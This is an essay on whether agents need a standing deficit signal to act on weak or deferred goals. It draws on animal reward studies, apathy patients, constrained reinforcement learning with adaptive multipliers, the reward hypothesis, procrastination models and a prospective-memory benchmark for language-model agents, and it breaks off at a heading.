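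In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever for a brief electric current to certain parts of the brain. The current didn't feed them or relieve any obvious need. When the experimenters switched it off, the rats soon stopped pressing. J. A. Deutsch later proposed that each burst both rewarded the rat and created a short-lived drive for the next one, which would explain why the rats stopped so quickly. But that drive can't explain the first press, because the rat would have acquired it by pressing.

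Animals also learn to work for food without being hungry first. Reichenbach and colleagues put a pellet dispenser in the home cages of mice that had free access to food, and the mice learned to operate it. Some of the mice had AgRP neurons that were bad at sensing the body's energy supply. These mice learned the task as well as the others, but worked less hard for sugar during a fast. Poor sensing of the deficit therefore reduced the extra effort that hunger produces, but didn't stop the mice from learning to work for food.

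Hunger can also create a preference that outlasts it. Chen and colleagues stimulated mice in a single session before offering them a new kind of pellet, and the mice ate a lot of those pellets in later sessions without stimulation. The effect disappeared once the mice had spent a night with the pellets in their home cage. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* describes the wider pattern, in which a situation that an animal has learned to associate with hunger can make it eat when it isn't short of energy. The animal doesn't need a deficit to act on the preference, even though a deficit helped form it.

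All of these animals had some needs. Mice with unlimited food still get hungry between meals, and a drive theorist could add a drive for sweetness or novelty. But if every pursuit counts as evidence of another drive, no experiment could count against the theory. The question is easier to settle for a simple program, because its designers can list every variable that affects its choices and check whether any stays raised while the reward is absent. The robot's two route values do not stay raised during that time.

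### When a deficit changes what a cue is worth

Some pursuits do depend on a deficit. In a 2013 experiment, *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when one lever appeared, a very salty solution would flow into their mouths, and that another lever meant sugar. The rats approached the sugar lever and shrank from the salt lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium.

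In his theory of incentive salience, Berridge distinguishes "wanting", a cue's power to attract an animal, from "liking", the pleasure of the reward when it comes. The salt lever attracted the rats before they had ever had a chance to enjoy its salt.

A learner that stored only one number for the lever, say, −10 from unpleasant experience, couldn't do this. Multiplying −10 by a positive factor for bodily state can never make it positive. Treating "short of sodium" as a separate state, as Keramati and Gutkin do, doesn't help a learner that relies only on stored values, because it has never been in that state and would have to taste the salt again there before it had a value to use. The rats must have retained something about what the lever predicted, and their brains must have been able to revalue it when their need changed.

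An artificial agent could do the same if it stored the prediction "this lever brings salt" and had a sodium gauge. But the rats had approached the sugar lever when they weren't short of sodium, so the experiment is not evidence that every cue needs a deficit to be attractive. For an option whose value stays the same, such as the robot's east route, a gauge would add nothing.

### Need without action

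An animal can also have a deficit and not act on it. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* (Cassidy and Tong, 2017) describes mice that can't make dopamine. These mice stop feeding a few weeks after birth, although they need food as much as any other mouse. A drug that the body converts into dopamine restores their feeding and growth.

People with anorexia nervosa restrict their eating despite a severe shortage of energy. Di Lodovico, Hamelin and colleagues (2024) argue in *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* that food makes these patients anxious and that avoiding it brings temporary relief. These patients have a deficit, but a competing motive outweighs it. The mice without dopamine, by contrast, seem to have lost something that turns a need into action.

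Cassidy and Tong also report a more selective effect in rats that have lost dopamine only in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. These rats still take a reward when it requires little effort, but when it requires a lot, they switch to something easier. They still prefer the reward but will do less to get it. The same damage might stop a rat from acting on a mild preference unless doing so took almost no effort.

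### People who act when asked

Damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select and start actions, can cause extreme apathy. The French neurologists Dominique Laplane and Bruno Dubois described it as *auto-activation deficit*. "Deficit" here means a lost ability to start acting, not the absence of some outcome. A patient may sit for hours doing nothing, without being bored or unhappy, and say afterwards that their mind was empty. If someone asks them a question or gives them a task, they can often respond almost normally.

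These patients feel no uneasiness and do not act on their own, which Locke might have taken as support for his view. But they do act when asked, and there is no sign that the request has to make them uneasy first. The damage could also have removed their restlessness and their initiative separately, in which case the loss of one wouldn't explain the loss of the other.

Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested such patients in *Disconnecting Force from Money* (2008). In one task, the patients could squeeze a handgrip as hard as the experimenters told them to. In another, they could win more money by squeezing harder, and the amount at stake varied. Healthy people squeeze harder for larger sums. The patients largely failed to do so, even though larger sums still produced larger changes in how well their skin conducted electricity, a sign of emotional arousal.

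The skin responses suggest, though not conclusively, that the patients still preferred more money and had lost only the power to act on the preference. A large sum might catch someone's attention without making them want it. Whether the preference survived also depends on what a preference is. On the motivational theory of desire, a patient who will not squeeze harder for more money has lost much of the desire for it, although they may keep a disposition to act when prompted. On Smithies's hedonic theory, they keep the desire if they would still be pleased to imagine winning, which is hard to know because many patients are emotionally flat. The most cautious reading is that they can still tell which outcome is better, but that this no longer determines how much effort they make.

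Patients with apathy don't seem to have lost a signal that something is missing. The body doesn't regulate how much prize money a person has, and healthy people squeeze harder for a larger prize without first being short of that amount. The damage seems to affect how expected reward leads to effort.

An exact reward maximiser cannot, by definition, have this kind of apathy, but a trained system could have something like it. One part of the system might rank outcomes reliably while the part that starts actions made little use of the ranking. For example, a program might be able to identify the better of two results but act only when prompted. Engineers could make such a system act by connecting the ranking to the part that starts actions, without giving it hunger. The system might then begin to act on preferences that nobody had noticed while it was passive.

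## Weak goals that stronger goals always outbid

The warehouse robot earns 10 for each step of delivering and 1 for each step of tidying, so it never tidies while orders keep coming. This is the right behaviour, judged by the robot's reward. Its actions follow its ranking of the two tasks, whereas in patients with severe apathy something seems to go wrong between ranking and acting.

The designers may still want the robot to spend at least 20% of its time tidying and to deliver as much as it can otherwise. The obvious remedy is to add a bonus b to the reward for tidying. If the robot tidies on a share p of its steps, its average reward per step is then

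10(1 − p) + (1 + b)p = 10 + (b − 9)p

This is a straight line in p. The best share is 0% if b is below 9, because the line slopes down, and 100% if b is above 9, because it slopes up. At exactly 9 the line is flat and all shares are equally good, so no bonus makes 20% the only best choice.

A more complex reward wouldn't help if every step looks the same to the robot and the reward depends only on what it does in that step. Any such reward just assigns one number to delivering and one to tidying. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves more generally that when rewards depend only on the current step, each state has a set of best actions, and every policy that chooses only from those sets is equally good. So no such reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy.

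### A weight that grows with neglect

Suppose the designers replace the fixed bonus with a multiplier. It starts at 0, rises by 0.2 for every step of delivering and falls by 0.8 for every step of tidying, but never below 0. The robot tidies whenever 1 plus the multiplier exceeds 10.

| Step | Multiplier before the step | 1 + multiplier | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Delivers |
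| 46 | 9.0 | 10.0 | Delivers (a tie) |
| 47 | 9.2 | 10.2 | Tidies |
| 48 | 8.4 | 9.4 | Delivers |
| 49 | 8.6 | 9.6 | Delivers |
| 50 | 8.8 | 9.8 | Delivers |
| 51 | 9.0 | 10.0 | Delivers (a tie) |
| 52 | 9.2 | 10.2 | Tidies |

After a build-up of about 45 steps, the robot tidies on every fifth step. Four steps of delivering add 0.8 to the multiplier, and one step of tidying subtracts the same amount.

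The multiplier counts how many steps of tidying the robot is behind. After 1,000 steps, a 20% share would be 200 steps of tidying, but the robot has done 191, so the multiplier is 9. The robot never makes up this backlog, because it only tidies when the backlog is larger than 9. Since the backlog stays fixed, it lowers the share less as time passes, and the share rises from 19.1% after 1,000 steps to 19.9% after 10,000.

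This is a standing deficit signal. It consists of a stored number and a comparison, and neither requires a feeling.

With this rule, the strength of the preference affects only how long the robot takes to start. If tidying earned 0.01 instead of 1, the robot would first tidy on step 51 instead of step 47, and would still settle at tidying 20% of the time. If delivering earned 1,000, it would first tidy on step 4,997 and then settle at the same share. The designers chose the 20%, and rewards of 10 and 1 give the robot no reason to aim for it.

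### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of problem in general in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises one reward while keeping the average of each of several other rewards above a target. Their main example has three places. From the first, the agent must move to the second or the third. From either of those, it can stay or return to the first. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of the second and third places, and as much of the rest as possible in the first.

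One solution is to choose between the two available moves with a fair coin toss at every step, which gives each place a third of the agent's time. But no fixed weights make this the only optimal policy. Suppose each step in the first place is worth 1, and each step in either of the other two is worth that place's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent does best by returning to the first place as often as it can, which is every other step. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent does best by staying in that place forever. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that no linear combination of the rewards induces the desired policy.

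Their fix is to make the multipliers part of the agent's state. During training, the agent practises with many different values of the multipliers and learns what to do for each. Any standard reinforcement learning method will do for this, because with the multipliers held fixed it is an ordinary reward problem. The multipliers start to move once the agent is running. After each short period, the program updates them:

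new multiplier = old multiplier − step size × (average reward in the period − target)

If the result is negative, the program sets it to 0. This limits the credit an agent can build up by exceeding a target. Without that limit, a robot that tidied for 100 steps during a quiet morning would start the afternoon with a multiplier of −80 and deliver for more than 400 steps before it tidied again.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent run in this way meets every target in the long run, with probability 1. Its average main reward also comes within half the step size times B² of the best possible, where B is the most by which a single step's reward can differ from its target. The warehouse robot's best average while meeting its target is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. With a step size of 1 and a B of 0.8, the theorem guarantees an average of at least 7.88, and the robot's long-run average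 in the trace above is 8.2.

The theorem assumes that some policy exceeds every target by some margin. If the designers asked for 60% tidying and 60% deliveries, no policy could meet both targets, and the multipliers would grow without limit.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent ever finds a good fixed policy. In a simulation of the three places, the agent switched between always leaving the second place and always staying there. It didn't spend the required third of its time there in any single run of ten steps, but it averaged a third over all the runs. If someone froze the multipliers at any moment, the agent would keep following one of these two policies, neither of which meets the requirement. In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four targets in each of 100 long runs.

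An earlier blog post by Szepesvári, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), treated similar switching as a fault. He simulated an agent with two actions and a target of choosing one of them 50% of the time. When the policy adapted quickly and the multiplier slowly, the probability of that action kept swinging between its extremes. When the multiplier adapted faster than the policy, the probability settled at 50%. Once the policy has settled, it can do without the multiplier, so the signal may have been necessary only for finding that policy.

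### Can one reward express the goal?

These results bear on Rich Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which is that everything people mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. If the hypothesis is true and "spend at least 20% of the time tidying" is a goal, some reward should express it.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the agent's latest experience, can express. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours and a ranking of whole sequences of events. A Markov reward can express many tasks of each kind, but they proved that it can't express all of them. In one counterexample, the agent should take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state. A reward for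 each state and action can't express this task because the right action in one state depends on the action chosen in the other.

Szepesvári concluded that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints. He showed that a constrained problem cannot, in general, be turned into an ordinary one with the same states and actions.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) attribute the problem to the goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a Markov reward can express it if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. Constrained goals can violate two of these, including *independence*, which requires that if A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C.

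For the robot, let A be an 80/20 split between delivery and tidying, B constant delivery and C constant tidying. A is better than B because B misses the 20% tidying target. But a coin toss between A and C gives an expected 60% tidying and an average reward of 4.6, while a coin toss between B and C gives 50% and 5.5. Both meet the target and the second has the higher reward, so the preference reverses. The other axiom, *continuity*, also fails. A 60/40 split ranks between A and B, but no mixture of A and B is exactly as good as it, because even a tiny chance of B brings the expected share of tidying below 20%.

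Bowling and colleagues have a point about this version of the goal. A robot that tossed a coin on its first day to decide whether to deliver for ever or tidy for ever would meet a target for the expected share, but the designers probably want a reasonable split in every run. Preferences over actual runs can obey the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues note that, when they do, one can always define the reward for a step as the change it makes to the value of the whole history.

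If the designers want exactly one step of tidying in every two, a step of tidying now makes delivering the better next step, and a step of delivering makes tidying better. This goal breaks the fifth axiom, under which putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. To express such a goal with a single reward, the designers can let the reward depend on how many steps the robot has taken and how many of them it spent tidying. In general, a reward for this kind of goal requires a complete memory of what has happened. The defence of the reward hypothesis therefore brings back a record of neglect, although the record is part of the reward and the robot may not need to store it.

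### Other ways to reach 20%

Several simpler designs also produce an 80/20 split. Their behaviour after an interruption can show whether they contain a record of neglect. Suppose a fallen pallet blocks the untidy aisle for 100 steps, so the robot can only deliver.

| What divides the robot's time | What the robot has to store | What it does when the aisle is clear |
|---|---|---|
| A multiplier | How far behind it is | Tidies for about 25 steps in a row |
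| A random choice, with a 20% chance of tidying | Nothing about the past | Carries on as before |
| A clock that calls for tidying every fifth step | Its place in the cycle | Carries on as before |
| Diminishing returns on time spent tidying | The share of time it has spent so far | Tidies until the share is back at 20% |
| Mess that builds up and carries a growing penalty | Nothing, if it can see the mess | Clears the mess and goes back to delivering |

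The random policy is the clearest counterexample to the claim that an agent needs a deficit signal to act on a weak goal. Szepesvári proves that, for any constrained problem with a single discount factor, it is enough to consider policies that need no memory of the past but may choose at random. With n constraints, the agent never needs to choose at random in more than n states.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also say that averaging all the policies their multipliers produce gives a single policy with the same long-run shares. This is hard to do with large neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour.

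The random policy tidies unevenly. Over 100 steps, its share of tidying will usually fall between 12% and 28%, and about 1% of the time it will go 20 steps without tidying at all. Szepesvári adds that random choices are hard to defend to customers, who may want to know why a website treated them differently. But no known method can quickly determine, in general, whether a policy without memory or randomness can meet a given set of constraints.

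Even with the original rewards, a softmax robot would also tidy 20% of the time if its temperature were about 6.5. But at that temperature, it would take an east route worth 0.01 more on only 50.04% of its trips.

An exact reward maximiser with a clock can also act on a weak preference. If tidying is worth 11 on every fifth step and 1 on the others, and the robot knows which step it is on, tidying every fifth step is the only optimal policy. This doesn't contradict the straight-line argument, because the steps no longer all look the same to the robot. The clock is an internal variable that changes, but it isn't a deficit signal, because it advances whether or not the robot tidies. If the pallet is in the way on a fifth step, the robot misses that chance to tidy. A counter that reset only when the robot tidied would instead record how long tidying had been neglected.

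Diminishing returns are more complicated. Suppose the designers value a share p of time spent tidying at 2 ln p, so the first few minutes are worth a lot and later ones less. The total is then 10(1 − p) + 2 ln p, which has a single peak at p = 0.2. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that no fixed reward for each state and action can express curved goals like this one.

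If the robot pursues such a goal one step at a time, it has to compare the 10 it gets for delivering with the extra value of more tidying, which is 2 / p, where p is the share of tidying so far. At a share of 10%, more tidying is worth 20, so the robot tidies. At 30%, it is worth about 6.7, so the robot delivers. Each step of delivering lowers the share and makes tidying worth more, so the share works like a multiplier. The robot could avoid keeping track of the share by working out in advance that 20% is best and tidying with 20% probability at each step.

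Diminishing returns can also come from the surroundings. Suppose a step of tidying clears all the mess, and the robot gets a penalty of 0.72 on the first delivery after tidying, 1.44 on the second, 2.16 on the third and so on. If it tidies every fifth step, its average reward is 6.76. Tidying every fourth step gives 6.67 and every sixth step gives 6.70, so a plain reward maximiser tidies every fifth step. The robot can see from the mess on the floor how long it has neglected tidying, so it needs a camera but doesn't have to store anything. The growing penalty for the mess has the same effect as a growing weight.

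A record can even take effect without making the weak goal gradually more attractive. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, argue that the state doesn't need a multiplier if the agent can track how much of a safety budget it has left. Once the budget is gone, the agent gets a very large penalty for each step. This turns the constraint back into an ordinary reward problem and is meant to satisfy the constraint in every run, whereas a multiplier satisfies it on average.

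For the robot, a simple version would allow up to 80 steps of anything other than tidying in a 100-step shift. A robot that discounts future reward would deliver for the first 80 steps and tidy for the last 20. This would meet the target but wouldn't keep the warehouse tidy during the shift.

### When the multiplier exists only in training

Engineers often use multipliers because good fixed weights are hard to find. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, and with two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a character that met both and still did well at its main task. With all three, none of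 the 343 combinations did.

This result is weaker than Calvo-Fullana and colleagues', because a finer search or better training might have found weights that worked. But it suggests that the difficulty is common in practice and isn't limited to exact ties.

Roy and colleagues adjust the weights automatically during training, so that each one rises while the character breaks the corresponding rule and falls while it complies. They found that if the character takes a long time to discover how to follow a rule, that rule's weight becomes very large and makes learning unstable. They therefore rescale the weights so that, together with the weight on the main task, they always add up to 1.

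Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the main reward and taught a Sony robot with six wheeled legs to stand up using only constraints, such as a limit on how far its final pose could be from upright. The method worked in simulation and on the real robot, while five reward functions they had designed by hand failed in simulation.

The multipliers were a growing record of failure that shaped the policy, but they changed only during training. The finished robot's policy receives the robot's joint positions and movements, the time since it started and its recent commands, but no multiplier. So using a deficit signal in training isn't evidence that the trained agent has one. A fixed policy like this also can't make up for time lost to a fallen pallet unless its inputs contain information about what it has missed.

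### Older models with the same device

Psychologists used growing weights long before engineers applied them to reinforcement learning. In The Dynamics of Action (1970), John Atkinson and David Birch proposed that a tendency to do something grows while the situation encourages it and shrinks as the person acts on it. A tendency that the person doesn't act on persists, and the person switches activity when another tendency becomes the strongest. The robot's multiplier follows almost the same rule, since it gains 0.2 on every step and loses 1 for each step of tidying.

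In their model, weak tendencies get a share of time without anyone setting a target. Over a long period, a tendency must lose as much through action as it gains through encouragement. If acting on a tendency reduces it at the same rate for every activity, each activity's share of time is roughly proportional to the force encouraging it. With forces of 10 for delivering and 1 for tidying, tidying would get about 1/11 of the time, or 9%. An exact reward maximiser with rewards of 10 and 1 for the same activities would spend no time tidying.

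The psychologist Dietrich Dörner built a similar competition into his Psi theory, a model of the mind that he and others have run as a computer program. The model's needs include food, water, acceptance by others, certainty and competence, and distance from a need's set point produces an urge. Several motives can be active at once. Which one controls behaviour depends on how strong its urge is, how urgent it is and how likely the agent is to satisfy it.

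If the pallet blocked the aisle permanently, the robot's multiplier would keep rising, and a robot that followed its rule literally would drive to the pallet and stay there. A Psi agent would do something else, because it gives less weight to a motive with a low likelihood of success.

Dörner's theory also includes a threshold that favours whatever the agent is already doing. If the robot's current activity got an advantage of 2, the robot would deliver for 24 steps and then tidy for 6, instead of delivering for 4 and tidying for 1. It would still spend 20% of its time tidying, but would switch tasks far less often. The theory has so many adjustable parameters that it is hard to test as an account of people, but that doesn't affect its use as a design.

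An operating system scheduler that always runs the highest-priority job may never run a low-priority one, a problem programmers call starvation. Many schedulers prevent it by *ageing*, or raising a job's priority the longer it waits. This rising priority fits the definition of a standing deficit signal, but few people would conclude that the scheduler has needs.

### A common scale

The multiplier puts neglect on the same scale as reward, so the robot can compare 1 + 9.2 with 10. *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026) describes a talk in which Shenhav, who studies decision-making at UC Berkeley, argued that any agent with several goals needs a common scale. Without one, a mind with separate objectives, such as gaining information and staying fed, would need something to choose between them. Unless the objectives met very demanding conditions, this would amount to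 a little person inside the head, whose own choices would need explaining. Shenhav proposed that the common scale is *affect*, or how good or bad the agent expects each outcome to feel.

A member of the audience asked why the brain couldn't optimise several objectives at once. Shenhav replied that his proposal allows many kinds of value, as long as a single code expresses them all. A single code is reasonable for an agent that chooses by comparing. But the clock and the random policy divide the robot's time between two goals without comparing them, and neither contains a little person. Both handle surprises badly, so Shenhav could still say that no such rule would get anyone through an ordinary day.

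Even if he is right about the common scale, it doesn't follow that weak goals need a deficit signal. The original robot had a common scale and never tidied. The argument also doesn't show that the scale has to measure feeling, since any number that allows the comparison would do.

In work by one of Shenhav's students, people listed their goals for the next day and the outcomes they expected from pursuing or not pursuing each one. How bad it would be not to complete a goal was a better predictor of what they pursued than how good it would be to complete it. This pattern resembles Locke's account, but people were rating outcomes they expected, not a present feeling of lack. A reward maximiser makes the same kind of comparison when it subtracts the value of leaving something undone from the value of doing it.

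## Deferred goals and what brings them back

The robot only has to replace the shelf label once, whereas it has to keep tidying. While an agent can neglect a recurring goal because it always acts on a stronger one, it can leave a one-off job undone even when no other goal competes, because it may always find it better to do the job a little later. It can also fail to do the job because nothing reminds it at the right moment.

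### Now, later or never

Suppose the robot has no other work, and replacing the label is worth 4 after subtracting the effort. With a discount factor of 0.99, doing the job one step later is worth 3.96, and 100 steps later about 1.46. An exact maximiser therefore does the job now, and would do so even if the job were worth only 0.004, because any delay would still lower the value.

The same pattern holds when another task competes for the robot's time. If replacing the label, worth 4, takes a step that the robot could use for a delivery worth 10, the job's net worth is 4 − 10 = −6. Delay shrinks this loss but never turns it into a gain, so the robot never does the job. If replacing the label were worth 15, the net worth would be 5 and the robot would do it immediately. Exponential discounting, which multiplies worth by the same factor for every step of delay, therefore leads the robot to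 do the job immediately or never, as long as the situation stays the same. The robot plans to do the job later only if it expects something to change, such as the delivery orders stopping at six o'clock.

The reward, for example, might change. Suppose it starts at 0 and rises by 1 for each step the robot waits. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is better until the reward reaches 99. At that point, waiting one more step is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, the same as doing the job immediately. Without discounting, waiting another step would always be better, so the robot would never do the job.

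Some agents maximise their average reward per step over an endless run, the measure that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used for their multipliers. A single reward of 4 adds 0.004 to the average over 1,000 steps, 0.000004 over a million, and nothing in the limit. The agent's average is therefore the same whether it does the job now, after any finite delay, or never. Designers can break the tie by requiring a policy that is best for every discount factor close enough to 1, known as Blackwell optimality. The robot then replaces the label at once.

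### Plans that keep moving

People's choices often fit *hyperbolic discounting* better, in which a reward D days away is worth its size divided by 1 + kD. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a job gives a reward of −4 on the day the agent does it and 5 the day after. Doing it today is worth −4 + 5/2 = −1.5. Doing it in ten days is worth −4/11 + 5/12, or about 0.05. The job has positive value on any day more than three days away, and the best date always seems about a week off. When that date arrives, the job is worth −1.5 again, so an agent that keeps revising its plans keeps postponing the job while still intending to do it.

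This can't happen with exponential discounting. At a factor of 0.9 per day, doing the job today is worth −4 + 4.5 = 0.5 and doing it tomorrow is worth 0.45, so the agent does it today.

The essay *Rational procrastination* describes someone who decides at noon to leave a phone call until later, because he values pleasure at noon much more than pleasure at 4pm. At 4pm his preferences have reversed, and he plays more of a computer game instead. By the end of the year he is miserable, although each decision was best by the preferences he had when he made it. He starts to wonder whether his calculations should assume that his future self will never make the call.

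A better option can also stop someone from acting on a modest one. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) shows that a person who is only partly aware of their self-control problems may pass up an attractive option because they plan to complete a better one, which they never complete. Suppose someone counts everything after today at half its value and doesn't realise that they will do the same tomorrow. With 30 days left to enjoy the results, a quick repair costs 1 and brings 1.5 a day. If that is the only option, they do it today, because it is worth 21.5 today and 21.25 tomorrow. Now add a renovation that costs 10 and brings 3 a day. It is worth 35 today and 38.5 tomorrow, so they plan it for tomorrow, and they make the same plan again the next day. The quick repair goes undone for more than three weeks.

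In the hyperbolic example, if the payoff were more than 12 instead of 5, the agent would prefer doing the job today to doing it on any later day. A weight that raised the payoff with each day of neglect would therefore get the job done eventually. But a binding commitment would also work, and a designer who can choose how an agent discounts can avoid the problem.

Even a consistent maximiser may put off a job that others might do. Suppose fitting the label reduces the robot's reward by 1, the robot has ten steps left before the deadline and doesn't discount future rewards, and at each step there is a 5% chance that another robot will fit the label. Waiting until the last step gives the robot a 37% chance of avoiding the work, with no risk of missing the deadline. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith's *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* studies games in which agents must together perform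 a certain number of unpleasant actions in a limited time. It finds that a reward-maximising agent tends to delay its share of the work when it can't see how the others behave. The agent eventually acts because of the deadline.

### Trusting a later self

The procrastination paradox comes from *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of idealised agents. It involves an endless series of steps with one agent at each. Each agent can press a button, and it gets a utility of 1 if it or any later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. All the agents follow the same rule, which is to press the button unless they can prove that a later agent will press it.

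The first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or leave it alone, and will leave it alone only if it has proved that a later agent will press it. The first agent trusts the second's proofs, so it concludes that somebody will press the button either way, and it leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains this failure with a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. The theorem shows that if each theory in an endless series includes ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound, the theories can be true only of "nonstandard" number systems, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). Such a theory can therefore include the claim that somebody presses the button at some step, even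 though no agent at an ordinary step ever does.

Real agents don't have infinitely many steps, so the paradox matters mainly to researchers who want an AI system to be able to trust its successors. But it also shows that knowing an outcome is missing may not be enough to make an agent act. Every agent in the series knows that nobody has pressed the button, so a light that stayed on until somebody did would give them no new information.

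Making delay slightly worse solves the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing now is worth 1 and leaving it to a later agent is worth at most 0.99. Pressing now is also better if the agent is only 99.9% sure that a later one will press. A small penalty for every step without a press would have the same effect. That penalty would be a response to the absence of the outcome, but discounting and doubt favour pressing now without any such response.

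### Goals that nobody is considering

All these agents at least consider the job. An exact maximiser considers every available action at every step, so it never needs to be reminded of a goal. Real agents consider only a few options at a time, and a goal they aren't considering has no effect on what they do, however much it is worth.

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon asked how a mind that does one thing at a time could serve many goals. Part of his answer was a queue, in which the mind works on one goal until it has achieved it, done well enough, run out of time or tried everything it knows, then moves to the next. Some needs are too urgent to wait, so Simon added an *interrupt*, a process that monitors the world in the background and can halt the current activity.

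Simon named three sources of interrupts: sudden events such as loud noises, which can signal danger; bodily needs, which produce internal signals when a supply is running low; and memories, as when a chance association makes someone anxious. Only the bodily needs are clearly deficits, because a loud noise can interrupt an animal that lacks nothing.

The philosopher Aaron Sloman and his student Luc Beaudoin distinguished three properties of a goal. Its *importance* is how much it matters whether the agent achieves it. Its *urgency* is how soon the agent has to act. Its *insistence* is its power to get the agent's attention. Beaudoin's example was a robot nursemaid looking after robot babies, which can fall into ditches or run down their batteries. While it carries one baby to the charger, it has to notice another that is near a ditch, but it can't stop to assess everything it sees.

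In their design, a filter protects the robot's attention by letting a goal through only if its insistence exceeds a threshold, which rises when the current task is delicate. The robot has to estimate insistence with quick, rough rules, because a careful assessment would use up the attention the filter protects. Those rules can be wrong, so a ringing phone may interrupt an important conversation, while a tax return may not come to mind until after it is due.

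Suppose the warehouse robot's threshold is 1 when it is idle and 5 when it is carrying something fragile. Driving past the old label gives the goal of replacing it an insistence of 3, which exceeds the threshold when the robot is idle but not when it has a fragile load. An alarm on Friday afternoon gives the goal an insistence of 8, which exceeds the threshold in both cases. The rest of the time the goal's insistence is 0, even though the label is still out of date and replacing it is just as important.

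Insistence can also track a lack, as with a battery warning that gets louder as the charge falls. But the label shows that a cue or timer is enough. In a bounded agent, something has to bring a deferred goal back, but it need not stay active while the agent does other things.

The same requirement applies to an idle preference, such as the robot's preference for tidying over standing still. When the orders stop, the robot tidies if its policy checks what else it could do. If it only ever checks for orders, it will stand still in an untidy warehouse even though it still prefers tidying, rather like the patients who act only when someone prompts them.

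### A simulated week for language models

*Prospective memory* is the ability to carry out an intention later, while busy with something else. One psychological test of it is Virtual Week, a board game in which players go through seven imaginary days and have to remember errands at the right times. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts the game for language-model agents.

The week has 80 steps. At each step the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three ways to continue. It also sees a menu of errands and can carry out any that are due. Over the week, the menu mixes real tasks with 74 distractors. Of the 83 tasks, 57 depend on an event and 26 on the time. Seven come up on one day but fall due on a later one. Messages also change the plan 11 times by cancelling, rescheduling or replacing a task.

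Some cues don't appear in the scene, so the agent sees them only if it decides to check one of 11 information sources, which include a clock, an email inbox and a library's list of reserved books. Liu and Gabriel ran an ideal player through the week and confirmed that an agent that checks everything it needs to can complete every task on time.

Because the menu lists the errands, the agent never has to recall one from nothing. It has to know which are real and which are due. The score, called F1, is

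2 × correct actions / (2 × correct actions + wrong actions + missed actions)

If three tasks are due and the agent does two of them and nothing else, it scores 80%. If it does one of the three and adds an irrelevant action, it scores 40%. An agent therefore can't do well by choosing everything on the menu or by never acting.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Llama 3.3 70B, two Mistral models and three sizes of Qwen3. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Liu and Gabriel ran each model through the week in six arrangements and calculated results for two more by applying voting rules to the records from one of the six.

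| Arrangement | Mean F1 | Wrong actions in all eight runs | Tasks from an earlier day done on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with no help | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% |
| One agent with a to-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% |
| One agent that can switch on a regular nudge | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% |
| A nudge every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 32.1% |
| A nudge every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% |
| Three specialist agents and a coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 10.7% |
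| The specialists, by majority vote | 37.2% | 655 | 17.9% |
| The specialists, by unanimous vote | 35.3% | 279 | 16.1% |

The best mean score was 65.1%, across all eight models with the optional nudge. The paper's abstract attributes this score to an agent using GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with the same nudge, the highest score in the study.

The optional nudge's lead depends on one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9% with it. Three of the other models did slightly worse with the nudge than with no help. Without Qwen3-8B, the to-do list would have come first, at 65.0% against 64.1% for the nudge. Each model went through the same week only once in each arrangement, so differences of a few points may be chance.

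### How the agents failed

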